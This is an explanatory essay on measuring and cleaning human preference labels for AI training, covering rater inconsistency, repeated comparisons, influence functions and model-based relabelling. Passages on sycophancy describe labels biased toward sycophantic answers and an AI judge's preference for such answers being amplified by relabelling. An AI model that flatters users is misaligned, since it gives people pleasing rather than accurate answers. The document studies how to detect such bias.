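Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* what a developer can learn from anonymous choices between two answers. An even split can have at least three causes:

| Cause of a 50:50 vote | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their earlier choice | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
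| Two equal groups hold firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The anonymous votes look the same in all three cases, however many there are. Repeating the question to the same raters identifies the firm disagreement, and an option to abstain identifies the missing preferences. To separate all three, a developer needs both. The amount of lasting disagreement is

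τ = 2 × (disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves).

If two raters disagree on 45% of repeated pairs and individual raters contradict themselves on 15%, τ is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A high τ doesn't show that the disagreement is about values. A rater who misreads the buttons every time is as consistent as one with a firm conviction, and Saravanan and colleagues say that lasting disagreement need not be meaningful. Their formula also assumes that raters judge each repeat afresh, but people may remember their earlier choices.

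The data requirements are also high. Their guarantee requires about 15,000 ordinary labels and 3,800 repeats to classify one pair with 95% confidence when the true values are at least 0.2 away from the cut-offs. The guarantee is conservative, and their simulations used far fewer, but a developer would still have to pool many similar pairs.

Two-way choices also hide which groups exist among the raters. Suppose that in one population, half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, so they look identical if each rater makes only one comparison. A single full ranking is enough to distinguish them, because the middle answer is always B in the first population and C in the second. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*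 (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) establishes the general result that two-way comparisons cannot recover hidden types of annotator, while rankings of three or more answers can. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that finding the best single policy for different types of user takes extra information about the annotators, though even a little helps.

### How many times should one person answer?

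Repeated comparisons can also show how much a person cares. In a variant of the Pell Grant example, 80% of raters prefer leaving out the grant by 1 point and 20% prefer mentioning it by 5. Mentioning it is better by 0.2 points on average, but if each rater votes once, 59% of the votes go to leaving it out. If the same raters judged the pair many times, the minority would choose the answer that mentions the grant almost every time, which would reveal their stronger preference.

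Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeats this takes in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* If a person picks an answer with probability p, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two answers is

log[p/(1 − p)] = sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k.

Here p^k is the chance that the answer wins k times in a row, so a developer with d repeats can estimate the first d terms without knowing p. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats needed for each user-task pair therefore grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the developer wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method, which estimates each person's gap within fixed limits and averages the results, needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, because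 the limits bias its estimates.

The rate leaves out a constant that can be large. In the Pell Grant variant, the minority's preference is so strong that the estimate based on the first d terms doesn't favour mentioning the grant until there are about 40 repeats per rater. Aiyer and Shao also offer a version that draws the number of repeats at random and gives more weight to the rare long series. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons, though a few people still had to answer many times.

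People who see the same pair 40 times will probably repeat their first answer, which would make a mild preference look extremely strong. Real datasets also fall far short of these numbers. Aiyer and Shao describe a large public collection of 240,000 chatbot votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Labels without an opinion behind them

All of these methods assume that raters have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*, drawing on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They distinguish four types of response:

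- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context.
- **Measurement artefact:** the rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer properly.
- **Genuine preference:** the rater holds a real view, though it may not be fully settled.

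They first looked at PRISM, a set of conversations with AI models that users rated from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person had scored an identical answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. The researchers read these cases and sorted them by type:

| Type | Cases | Example of one person's scores for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
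| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that people who lead insurrections are not good: 63 and 85 |

These counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary data, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. Sorting the cases into types also required judgement, since the low score for the greeting could be explained equally well by a slip of the mouse or a missing opinion. The overall rate of inconsistency is unclear too, because the paper reports both 20% and 55% for similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold.

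The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, 7.9% of the ratings put the more harmful request at least 15 points below the milder one. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent or more harmful, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreements about wording.

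### Does removing inconsistent raters correct an error or silence a group?

Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the PluriHarms raters by an inconsistency ratio:

variance of a rater's scores within one theme / variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme, such as privacy, as they do overall. The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. This figure is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract describes it as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters. If the groups are equally large and rated the same requests, removing the less consistent group would shift the average by about half as much.

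The paper also reports that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The effect is smaller in its appendix, which uses repeated samples of five raters. Keeping only the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and keeping only the inconsistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change after keeping a random half, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

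There is a good case that removing these raters corrects an error. Random clicks pull a rater's average toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a rater would give a set of dangerous requests 90 each but clicks at random on 30% of them. Their average falls to 78, so they look 12 points more permissive than they are. Giving their labels full weight would teach a model that people mind these requests less than they do. Age, education, politics and other characteristics also explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter doesn't obviously remove one demographic group more than others.

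But the ratio can also make careful distinctions look like inconsistency, because it compares scores for different requests on the same theme. A rater who sees a large difference between asking how scams work and asking for a script to run one will give more varied scores than a rater who marks everything about fraud as dangerous. The first rater is more permissive and would look less consistent, so the filter would remove a real point of view, which people of different ages and political parties can share.

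Repeated items could show whether the removed raters' low scores reflect a view. They probably do if the raters give the same score when they see a request again, and probably don't if the scores scatter. PluriHarms contains no repeated items. Until someone runs that test, it seems safer to drop individual labels that change when the item is repeated than to drop people for varying within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

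One proposed basic check is to repeat 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that each person sees at least 15 to 20 repeats. This adds about $250 to a $5,000 job. Twenty repeats are enough to find people who guess. On two-way choices, a guesser matches at least 15 of their 20 earlier answers only 2% of the time, while a rater who is 90% consistent does so 99% of the time. Adding matched rewordings raises the extra cost to between 15% and 25%, and a full study with interviews and a second round of ratings adds more than 50%.

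Even a perfectly consistent rater may be measuring the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each would give the same rating when shown an item again, so their disagreement would look like a difference in values, although clearer instructions might remove it. To find such cases, a developer has to ask raters how they understood the question or compare how groups respond to particular items.

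### Tracing a bias to individual labels

Influence functions estimate how much each training label helps or harms a model. They need a small set of trusted comparisons. A label's influence is

−(gradient of the error on the trusted set) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the error on this label),

where each gradient describes how a small change to the model's parameters would alter the error, and H describes how sharply the training error curves. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would make the model do worse on the trusted set.

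Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores can identify biased labels in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. They measured how often a biased label had a higher influence score than an unbiased one. Guessing would give 50%, and other methods that score each label reached about 60%, while influence scores reached 80% for length and 71% for sycophancy. The method needed as few as 50 trusted comparisons, but the figure fell to 62% when they came from a different dataset.

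They also applied the method to the original labels. People reviewed the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence and 100 random ones:

| Comparisons | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels people should check, but not for reversing labels automatically. Reversing all 100 flagged labels would correct 47 and make 38 correct labels wrong.

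What counts as a bias also depends on the trusted set. To find length bias, Min and colleagues built a set in which the better answer was always short, so the method could also flag a label that rightly favoured a long answer. If the people who choose the trusted set share the raters' bias, influence functions will score the biased labels as helpful.

In another simulation, an expert labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert with different priorities labelled 8,218. Adjusting the non-expert's priorities using the influence scores raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 percentage points. The non-expert was a formula that followed the correction exactly, so real raters would probably improve less.

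### Letting a model relabel the data

Having another model correct the labels is much cheaper. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose the better answer four times for each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ignoring the original label. They kept pairs on which at least three of the four choices agreed and dropped evenly split ones as too vague. They also removed pairs with a toxic winning answer, an empty answer or two identical answers.

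Removing empty and identical answers is uncontroversial, but four choices by one model are not four independent opinions. Suppose GPT-4 favours one answer and picks it 80% of the time. The rule selects that answer in 82% of cases and the other in 3%, and drops the 15% where the four choices split evenly. The favoured answer then wins 97% of the labels that remain. If GPT-4 favours it because of a bias, such as AI judges' preference for sycophantic answers, relabelling has strengthened that bias and removed many of the cases where its choices disagreed.

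A reward model trained on the same raters is an even worse choice for this job. In the herbal tea example, such a model scores the tea above exercise, the better answer. If the developer reversed every label that contradicted the model, the share of votes for exercise would fall from 35% to zero. The same rule would also erase the votes of a sincere minority on a question of taste.

Testing reward models on relabelled data can also make them look better than they are. Liu and colleagues tested reward models on their cleaned data and found that some did little better than guessing. But this test measures agreement with GPT-4, so a reward model that shares GPT-4's biases would score well. When Liu and colleagues compared two reward models with human scores, the one that did better on the cleaned test also matched people better, which gives the test some independent support.

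Having a model relabel data is easiest to defend when the answer can be checked, as with arithmetic or a quotation. Otherwise, a model's disagreement with a label is a reason to have someone outside the original pool of raters judge the pair before changing the label.
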